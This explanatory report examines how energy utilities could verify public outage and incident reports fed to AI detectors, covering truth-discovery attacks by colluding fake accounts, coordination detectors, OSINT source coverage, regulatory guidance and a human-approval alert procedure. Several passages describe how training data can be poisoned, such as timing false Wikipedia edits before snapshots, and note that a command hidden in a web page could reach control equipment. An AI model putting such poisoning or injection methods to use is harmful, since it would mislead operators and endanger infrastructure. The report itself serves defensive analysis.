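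The fake workers answered much like everyone else on some targets where the attack had little chance of changing the estimate. This raised their weights on the remaining targets. When they made up 20% of the workforce, they had higher weights than the honest workers.

The researchers used one synthetic dataset and two real ones. One real dataset contained ratings by 38 workers of the emotion in 700 short texts, on a scale from −100 to 100. The other contained 936,989 temperature forecasts for 88 American cities from 152 sources. On the emotion ratings, an attacker controlling 10% of the workers raised the mean squared error to 93.69, which corresponds to a shift of roughly 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. The attack did more damage when the attacker could see more of the honest answers. Anyone can read public posts, but someone forging the first reports of an outage would have no honest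 ones to study.

Fang and colleagues also proposed two defences. The first sorts the reports about an item by value, divides them into groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It worked better, but it requires knowing that an attack is under way and how many workers are fake, which an operator would rarely know.

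Both defences reduced the error, but they became less effective as the share of fake workers grew. With 30% fake workers, the first defence still had a squared error of 14.57 on the temperature data, equivalent to an error of about 3.8 degrees. Honest workers were in the majority for every target item, so these tests don't show how well the defences work when fake workers outnumber honest ones.

Grouping is also risky when there are only a few reports. If the five outage reports are split into {95}, {100, 105} and {500, 500}, the middle group gives an estimate between 100 and 105. If they are split into {95, 100}, {105, 500} and {500}, the middle group averages 302.5. Further rounds don't correct this, because 105 and 500 are equally far from 302.5, so they keep equal weights. The researchers used four or five groups and at least ten workers per target, but many small outages would have fewer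 people reporting them.

More recent tests confirm that agreement among liars is the main danger. *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method* (2026) applied CRH and three other truth discovery algorithms to conflicting records of books' authors. With ten false sources that each gave a different wrong answer, CRH was right 58% of the time. When all ten gave the same wrong answer, that fell to 23%, and the other three algorithms fell to 10% or less. The paper's own method stayed at 63% in both cases because it ranks claims by a label stored with each one and ignores how many sources agree. An operator could similarly rank a utility's statement above any number of anonymous posts, but someone would have to assign the ranks correctly.

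Sources may collude to get paid, without trying to mislead anyone about the facts. *RDPP-TD* (2025), which deals with people paid to collect data on their phones, notes that workers may submit similar data to claim rewards fraudulently.

Language models have the same problem when they answer from documents they have looked up. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that a majority vote among the documents often amplified misinformation if the search returned a lot of it. It helped to tell the model how credible each source was. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) looks for a consistent majority among the documents, favouring those with higher search rankings or better reliability scores. Its mathematical guarantee holds only up to a limited number of corrupted documents. For a little-known substation, a few planted pages might exceed that limit.

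### Finding accounts that act together

All these methods would work better if the operator could count colluding accounts as one source. In the outage example, merging the two accounts that reported 500 would bring CRH's estimate back to about 100. Software that tries to find such accounts usually looks for pairs that share the same links, hashtags, reposts or wording unusually often, or at nearly the same time.

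It is hard to tell when two accounts are unusually similar, because very active accounts will share many popular hashtags by chance. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) estimates how similar two accounts would be if each had picked its items at random, given how active the accounts are and how popular the items are. In data from a Cuban influence campaign, two pairs of accounts had almost the same similarity score, about 0.74 out of 1. Chance would produce a score that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

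In tests on nine campaigns that platforms had already identified, the best version of the method had an average AUC of about 0.75. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen campaign account as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. The result varied from 1.0 for a Venezuelan campaign to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where the method tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious.

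The method also needs at least ten posts of the relevant kind from each account. In the test, about half of the campaign accounts and under 4% of the ordinary ones had that many. Accounts created to fake a single outage would not have enough posts to receive a score.

Other detectors agree better with the platforms' own decisions. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 Chinese-language accounts on X as coordinated. X had suspended 96.8% of them, compared with 22.0% of a sample of 57,200 Chinese-language accounts that the method had not flagged. The paper warns against treating these figures as accuracy rates, because X does not publish its reasons for individual suspensions. The number of accounts a detector finds can also depend heavily on its settings. *Attentional DoS* (2026), a study of repeated reposting on X, counted between 6,360 and 12,861 coordinated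 accounts when it required them to act within minutes of one another, but 84,804 when it looked for serial reposting instead.

Language models make coordination easier to hide. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) added invented campaigns, written by a language model, to real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels. A detector for identical text found every campaign in which the channels copied and pasted the message, but did no better than chance when each channel reworded it. A detector for simultaneous posting had an AUC of at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, but about 0.5, no better than chance, when they spread the posts over six hours.

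Comparing meanings worked much better. It separated the campaigns from ordinary channels almost perfectly when each campaign channel posted its message four times a day, even if half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. But when each posted one vaguer message a day, at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

Someone faking an outage has less freedom than these campaigns. They can reword the posts but can't spread them over six hours, because a burst detector reacts only to posts that arrive close together. Simultaneous posting is less useful as a clue to forgery, though, because real witnesses to a blackout also post at the same time.

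*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) first checks, without comparing accounts, whether the overall pattern of activity, such as the spread of a product's ratings, differs from normal by more than chance would explain. It then looks up which accounts took part, raising an account's score for each distorted case it appears in and lowering the score for each normal one.

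In tests that added fake reviews to real Amazon data, the AUC rose from 0.5 when the forger used each account once to about 0.8 when they reused accounts heavily. A utility could keep a similar record of which accounts contributed to alerts that its crews found to be false, which would help against someone who sends repeated false alarms. Guo and colleagues exclude one-off attacks and disposable accounts from their method's scope, so such a record would not help against a single forged burst.

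### When honest neighbours look like a campaign

During a blackout, people on the same street post within minutes of one another, name the same town and use many of the same words. Most coordination detectors treat these similarities as suspicious. The tests above did not include outages, but other tests show how such detectors behave when honest people respond to the same event.

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a classifier on state-backed Twitter campaigns and on ordinary groups, including members of the US Congress, British members of parliament and academics. It connected accounts that posted the same text, link or hashtag within a minute of each other. Its F1 score was 0.98 on campaigns represented in its training data but fell to 0.71 on new campaigns and groups, mainly because it flagged more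 innocent activity. About 60% of its flags were correct when roughly a third of the test cases were campaigns, but only 28% were correct when about a ninth were.

The researchers examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook honest groups for campaigns. On three of those days, a group was reacting to a specific event: the 2019 State of the Union address, the president's declaration of a national emergency that February, and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. The researchers found no such explanation for the other seven.

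Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that false alarms were also more common for some kinds of channels than others. The detector that compared meanings had to flag 16.6% of ordinary channels to find 80% of the channels in one of the quieter campaigns. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect and relay public reports, and none of the eight Israeli channels. During the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, a detector that compared wording flagged 56% of the relaying channels and 62.5% of the Israeli ones. Relaying channels may be among an operator's fastest sources, and they resemble one another because they repeat reports from the same agencies.

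Suppose a detector caught 80% of forged bursts of outage posts and wrongly flagged 16.6% of real ones, and one burst in 50 was forged. About ten of every eleven bursts it flagged would be real, so an operator that discarded flagged bursts would suppress far more true reports than false ones.

Merging accounts by mistake can do as much harm. If the software mistook the three honest neighbours in the earlier example for one person and counted them as a single report of 100, the two reports of 500 would outnumber it and the median would become 500. It is therefore safer to respond to a coordination warning by phoning the site than by deleting posts or recalculating the figures.

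It also helps to compare suspect accounts with ordinary accounts from the same conversation. Earlier research had suggested that some governments' Twitter campaigns were coordinating with one another. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added this comparison and found no statistically significant evidence of coordination between any pair of countries. For outages, the best comparison would be posts from earlier blackouts that the utility had confirmed, because almost any real blackout would look suspicious when compared with a normal day.

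Generated text may make these comparisons less useful. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also inserted their campaigns into a simulated Telegram where a language model wrote the ordinary posts. Those posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones, by the detector's measure, and every detector failed. Real people's posts are more varied than the simulated ones, but that difference could shrink if many people use language models to write their posts.

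### Which public sources have given useful warnings

Operators can also choose their sources in advance. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, August 2026) compares public sources of information about cyberattacks. OSINT, or open-source intelligence, is intelligence from public information. The study covers 54 confirmed attacks on critical infrastructure between 2010 and 2024, including 15 on energy. It also includes 12 control cases, mostly serious software flaws, with no publicly reported operational harm within 180 days.

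The researchers compared ten classes of source. They counted a source as covering an attack if it published something linked to that attack, usually through the same software flaw, malware, attacker or infrastructure. The last column below gives the typical warning time, based only on items published on or before the day of the attack.

| Source class | Attacks covered, of 54 | Control cases covered, of 12 | Median warning, days |
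|---|---|---|---|
| Security companies' public research | 42 | 4 | 24 |
| US-CERT alerts (US government) | 15 | 0 | 32 |
| VirusTotal (malware samples) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| British, German, French and Canadian cyber agencies | 6 | 0 | 13 |
| MalwareBazaar (malware samples) | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| CERT-UA (Ukrainian government) | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| OTX (shared threat data) | 3 | 0 | 17 |
| US list of exploited flaws, with joint advisories | 9 | 4 | 24 |
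| US National Vulnerability Database | 11 | 11 | 62 |
| US advisories on industrial control systems | 4 | 8 | 420 |

The last three sources covered at least as large a share of the control cases as of the attacks, but Emeksiz and colleagues don't consider them poor sources. These sources announce flaws whether or not anyone exploits them, so they are more useful for deciding what to repair than for predicting attacks.

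Security companies' research alone covered 77.8% of the attacks. Adding US-CERT alerts raised this to 92.6%, and then adding MalwareBazaar raised it to 96.3%. The research and alerts together covered all 15 energy attacks. Three sources picked at random from the first seven in the table covered 56.5% on average, 39.8 percentage points less than the best three.

Much of that gap comes from one source, the security companies' research. Of the 35 possible sets of three, 20 leave it out, and every set that includes it covers at least 77.8%. The researchers also chose the best three using the same 54 attacks on which they scored them, which biases the winning set's score upward. When they split the attacks by date and by country, company research still ranked first, but the best sources to add to it changed.

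The coverage figures are probably too high for attacks in general, because the study excluded attacks that had no public signal on or before the day they happened.

With only 12 control cases, the false-alarm rates are very uncertain. Six sources covered none of them, but a source that covers 22% of such cases in the long run would have about a 5% chance of covering none of the 12. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on the combined difference between groups of sources, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

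The small control group also makes precision look high. Company research covered 42 of the 54 attacks (77.8%) and 4 of the 12 control cases (33.3%), a precision of 91.3%. But the study has 4.5 attacks for every control case, while most software flaws never lead to a major attack. A company report raises the odds that a case is an attack by a factor of only about 2.3, so if one case in ten were an attack, precision would be about 21%.

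Emeksiz and colleagues measured how useful the sources have been and calculated what would happen if an adversary suppressed some of them. Without company research, the other seven sources they recommend for spotting attacks would still cover 70.4%. US-CERT, CERT-UA and the four national agencies alone would cover 38.9%. The researchers did not test how well the sources resist deliberate deception, for example by planting false warnings to see whether any source would publish them, and they leave formal modelling of an adversary to future work.

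Choosing sources for coverage can make deception harder to detect. The method favours sources that report on different attacks, because a second report on the same attack adds nothing to the total. Company research and US-CERT alerts together covered 50 of the 54 attacks, but only seven appeared in both. An operator that followed just these two sources would have had no second report to check against the first for the other 43.

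## What utilities and regulators require

Energy companies mostly decide for themselves which public sources to follow and how to check them. Governments have published a lot of guidance on AI since 2024, but little of it is binding, and most of it concerns data that companies produce themselves.

### Advice and binding rules

The Department of Energy's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024) announced a summary report on the benefits and risks of AI in the sector. The report included attacks on AI systems among the risks but gave utilities no new duties. The department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* describes a current research programme that works partly to protect the AI that companies use to operate or defend energy systems.

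In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published more detailed advice in *AI Data Security* (2025). In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) encouraged infrastructure operators to review this advice but did not require them to.

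In September 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, published *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), which ranks electric utilities' uses of AI by how much harm a failure would do and makes ten recommendations. In December, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors or controls physical processes, such as a pipeline's valves. Every action in the document is voluntary under its disclaimer.

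The main binding security rules for the North American grid are the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. They require companies that run the high-voltage grid to secure the computer systems it depends on. A false post can mislead a company's staff without affecting any of those systems. Stewart and colleagues conclude that the standards do not fully address the risks of AI, and that no widespread regulation covers AI in the electric sector. They also note that smaller utilities face less regulation, have adopted cloud services quickly and will probably adopt AI quickly too.

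The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it may not apply to most detectors. It treats AI as high-risk if a company uses it as a safety component in managing the supply of electricity, gas or heating. Software that closes a valve when it detects an explosion would probably qualify, but a service that only informs a security desk might not. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight, logs and protection against poisoned data. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the deadline depends on the amended text.

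| Document | Binding? | Does it cover public information? |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, April 2024 | No | By implication, as a route for attacks on AI |
| NSA and partners, May 2025 | No | Expressly, mainly as training data |
| Stewart and colleagues, September 2025 | No | By implication, as input that someone could manipulate |
| CISA and partners, December 2025 | No | By implication; it deals with operators' own data |
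| NERC's security standards | Yes | Not as a source that operators must verify |
| EU AI Act | Yes | By implication, if the detector counts as high-risk |

### Applying the advice to public reports

NSA and its partners want organisations to use authoritative sources as far as possible when training and operating AI. An operator that followed this strictly would have to ignore eyewitness posts, which are often the reason for using public information.

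For data collected from across the web, the agencies recommend consensus checks because they consider lists of trusted websites too arbitrary. For example, a developer might accept a picture's caption only if the same picture and caption appear on many different sites. This makes training data harder to poison. Consensus checks work badly for live alerts, because a real fire may have only one witness at first, and a forger can put the same claim on several sites.

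The agencies also suggest removing statistical outliers before training, but this could delete genuine reports of rare accidents, which are among the examples a detector most needs. They suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance is more likely to come from drift, meaning ordinary changes in the data, and an abrupt change from an attack. However, a hurricane changes what people post within hours, so an abrupt change may not be an attack, and an adversary who adds irrelevant posts slowly would produce a change that looks like drift.

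The agencies' advice on reference material is easier to apply. They recommend using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its pages twice a month at known times, so someone who makes a false edit just before a snapshot can get it into the published copy before other editors correct it. A detector that loaded the snapshot would keep the false edit after editors had removed it from the live page. The agencies cite an estimate that this method could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia. They also say that roughly $1,000 is often enough to poison a published dataset through expired web addresses, and $60 is enough in some cases.

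They advise organisations that cannot afford to check web-crawled data not to use it. A small utility may not have that choice if it buys a finished product whose vendor selects the data. CISA and its partners tell operators to demand details of a product's AI features and to have vendors warn them if the AI might give improper advice. Stewart and colleagues point out that smaller utilities often lack the bargaining power to get a provider to change its product.

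The December 2025 guidance is mostly about AI connected to physical equipment. Companies typically use language models on their business networks instead, and a detector that reads posts would normally run there. But the guidance's warning that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology still applies if the control room acts on the detector's alerts.

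### Following one alert

None of these documents contains a procedure for handling alerts based on public information, but an operator can assemble most of one from them. In a hypothetical example, a detector reports a fire beside a gas compressor station at 9:38 p.m. from three posts.

The software first saves the posts with their times and account details, the model version and the summary the model wrote, because account holders or the platform could delete the posts within the hour. NSA and its partners recommend logging the origin of data and its path through an AI system in a signed record that users can add to but not alter. CISA and its partners recommend keeping the system's inputs and outputs with timestamps.

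The security desk receives the alert **labelled "unconfirmed"**. This step has the weakest support in the guidance. Stewart and colleagues want operators to see the AI's confidence and the main reasons for its output, but a model can be very confident that three posts describe a fire when there is none. A more useful label would read "three posts, no other source, site not yet contacted". The label should stay on the alert if the desk forwards it, so that a government emergency centre doesn't mistake the company's message for confirmation.

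The desk then **looks for a second signal**. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI output against other sensors, including human senses. NSA and its partners list cross-verification as one way to keep false material out of training data. The gas pressure is normal, which is little help in judging whether there is a fire outside the fence, and nobody at the station answers the phone.

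Software could fetch the pressure reading automatically, but if a model that reads strangers' posts can also reach control equipment, a command hidden in a web page might reach that equipment too. The December guidance recommends that the control network send out selected readings without giving the AI standing access to the network.

The desk sends a guard immediately because doing so costs little. Shutting the station could cut off customers, so it needs **a named person's approval**, in this case the duty manager's. The December guidance and Stewart and colleagues both support human approval for high-impact actions, though neither specifies a named individual. Naming the person makes it clear who has to decide. Stewart and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, AI vendor, utility or operator is liable when an AI-enabled device causes trouble on the grid.

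The company also needs a deputy and a time limit, or nothing will be done when a call goes unanswered. It should decide in advance what happens when the time runs out. Stewart and colleagues argue that a temporary loss of power is better than a death or a wildfire, and cite operators in Utah who quickly cut power after a woman climbed onto a live transformer. The principle is sound, but it means that a forger has the best chance of causing a shutdown by inventing a danger to life.

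The manager decides to wait for the guard, and the desk logs the decision with the time, the available evidence and the checks that failed. The December guidance recommends giving the AI its own identity in the log so that an investigator can tell its actions from a person's. The desk should also log the alerts it ignores. The agencies want operators to compare false alarms with the number of real events, and a log of only the alerts that led to action would distort that comparison.

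At 10:05 the guard finds a farmer burning brush in the next field, and the desk **corrects the record**. NSA and its partners recommend storing changed data as a new entry signed by whoever made the change, so the desk adds a correction and keeps the original alert. It also keeps the posts from entering the next training set as an example of a real accident, because the agencies recommend removing inaccurate information from training data.

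The correction should say that the witnesses made an honest mistake. If the desk recorded every false alarm as an attack, the detector could learn to discount reports from people who had really seen smoke. The desk should also tell everyone who received the alert about the correction. The company will have to write that duty into its own procedures, because the advice on corrections covers datasets, not the people who acted on the data.

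### Audits, exercises and a missing entry

Little public evidence shows whether energy companies follow such a procedure, though New York's regulators may produce some. On 17 September 2026, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) reported that utilities were increasingly using AI for outage modelling, facility inspections and customer service. A week later, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'* (Walton, 2026) reported the regulators' concern that this creates new risks for critical infrastructure.

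The audit was only beginning, so these reports are evidence of the regulators' concerns, but not of how utilities behave. An outage model may use only weather data and telemetry, so to learn about manipulation, the auditors would have to ask which outside sources each system uses. They could then pick several past alerts and ask the utility to show what it checked, who approved the response and whether anyone corrected the record.

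Emergency exercises have included false messages for years. The Department of Energy's *Testing our Social Media Practices and Coordination Builds Trust in Our Messages* (2023) describes a drill on 1 August 2023 that combined cyberattacks with an approaching hurricane. The organisers simulated social media platforms and news broadcasts, added hours of comments from fictional citizens, and tried to deceive participants with a deepfake, a manipulated video or image of a person. Communications staff had to follow the conversation and publish accurate messages. Stewart and colleagues report that malicious use of social media is also a key feature of GridEx, NERC's large grid security exercise.

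The 2023 drill tested people who write public messages, and the department's account mentions no AI detector. It also gives no figures on how many participants recognised the deepfake or how long they took. A future exercise could feed staged posts into an isolated copy of a detector and measure how long staff take to find a second signal. Isolation would be essential because a staged post that leaked onto a real platform could become a false report.

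FedScoop found that the Department of Energy's inventory lists no risk mitigation for the emergency alert tool, though the department may have safeguards that the inventory omits. White House rules from April 2025 require agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI and to keep people overseeing it, but the department may have placed the tool outside that category. The inventory doesn't show whether anyone must confirm an alert before acting on it, or what happens when an alert is wrong.

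The Department of Energy's *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to locate cyberattacks on the grid, with a reported accuracy of 95%. The next phase of research will study hallucinations, because an invented detail could cause the tool to miss a real attack or report one that never happened. The tool works on grid data, so this research may not address false public reports.

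### How much a person should have to approve

The strongest argument for automation is that people can't read everything in time. Stewart and colleagues warn that manual work may not keep up during widespread outages and that tired or overloaded operators make more mistakes. They describe a pilot at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid. Staff there have traditionally sifted through large numbers of outage reports by hand, often under time pressure. In the pilot, an AI assistant extracts the relevant details and matches them with grid and weather data. Public posts are even more numerous and less orderly than these reports, which are the operator's own.

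The other argument is about staffing, and the Department of Energy used it to explain its alert tool. The Twitter system that Bauman and colleagues tested found roughly 23 bursts a day across the United States. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about four hours a day. But someone would have to be available at all times, which would take at least four full-time employees, and more to cover holidays and sick leave. A single utility with one alert every six days could give the task to staff already on duty.

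Averages understate the problem during a storm. If 100 alerts arrived in an hour, reviewing them would take nearly 17 hours of work. Software would have to group the alerts, fetch telemetry and put the most urgent cases first, even if people made all the final decisions.

The case for mandatory review depends on the losses from acting needlessly or too late, and on the detector's accuracy. Suppose that shutting a pipeline needlessly causes 100 units of loss, and that waiting for approval during a real emergency adds 10 units of damage. If 15 of 16 alerts are correct, as in the utility test, automatic shutdown causes an average loss of 6.3 units per alert, compared with 9.4 for review, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. Adding one forged alert to those 16 changes the averages to 11.8 for automatic shutdown and 8.8 for review. An operator therefore can't justify automatic shutdowns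 with accuracy figures from a period when nobody was trying to deceive the detector.

Stewart and colleagues propose automating gradually. The AI first runs alongside human staff for some months without affecting operations, then makes recommendations that people approve, and finally acts alone on specific functions if it meets clear criteria, such as being right 99% of the time. For rare events, checking that criterion would take far longer than a few months. To be 95% confident that a detector is right at least 99% of the time, a utility would need 299 correct alerts in a row, which would take almost five years at one alert every six days or so. Even then, the trial would show little about how the detector handles deliberate deception.

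Their report is less consistent about public messages. They say AI can fully automate outage texts to customers because a mistake does little harm, but elsewhere they call automated social media posts a risk because malicious use of social media can cause panic and complicate power restoration. The caution seems better founded for messages that rely on public reports. An automatic text about a nonexistent explosion would make a false report look official, while a text based on the utility's own meters carries much less of this risk.

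Required approval can also become a formality. Staff who trust the detector may approve everything, as research on automation bias would suggest. A reviewer who sees only the AI's summary also has little basis for refusing. Dia Adams, board chair of the think tank The AI Table, told FedScoop that public safety requires human involvement, transparent audit trails and tests under rare conditions. The tests matter as much as the approval because they can show whether reviewers ever reject a convincing false alert.

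A regulator could require human approval for disruptive actions and leave the rest to software. The detector could save posts, query meters and alert a guard without approval, but a person would decide whether to shut a pipeline, evacuate a site or warn the public. Small utilities could share a reviewer at night if the reviewer could reach someone at each site. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger to life, with a review soon after each use. The regulator would have to monitor how often companies used the exception.
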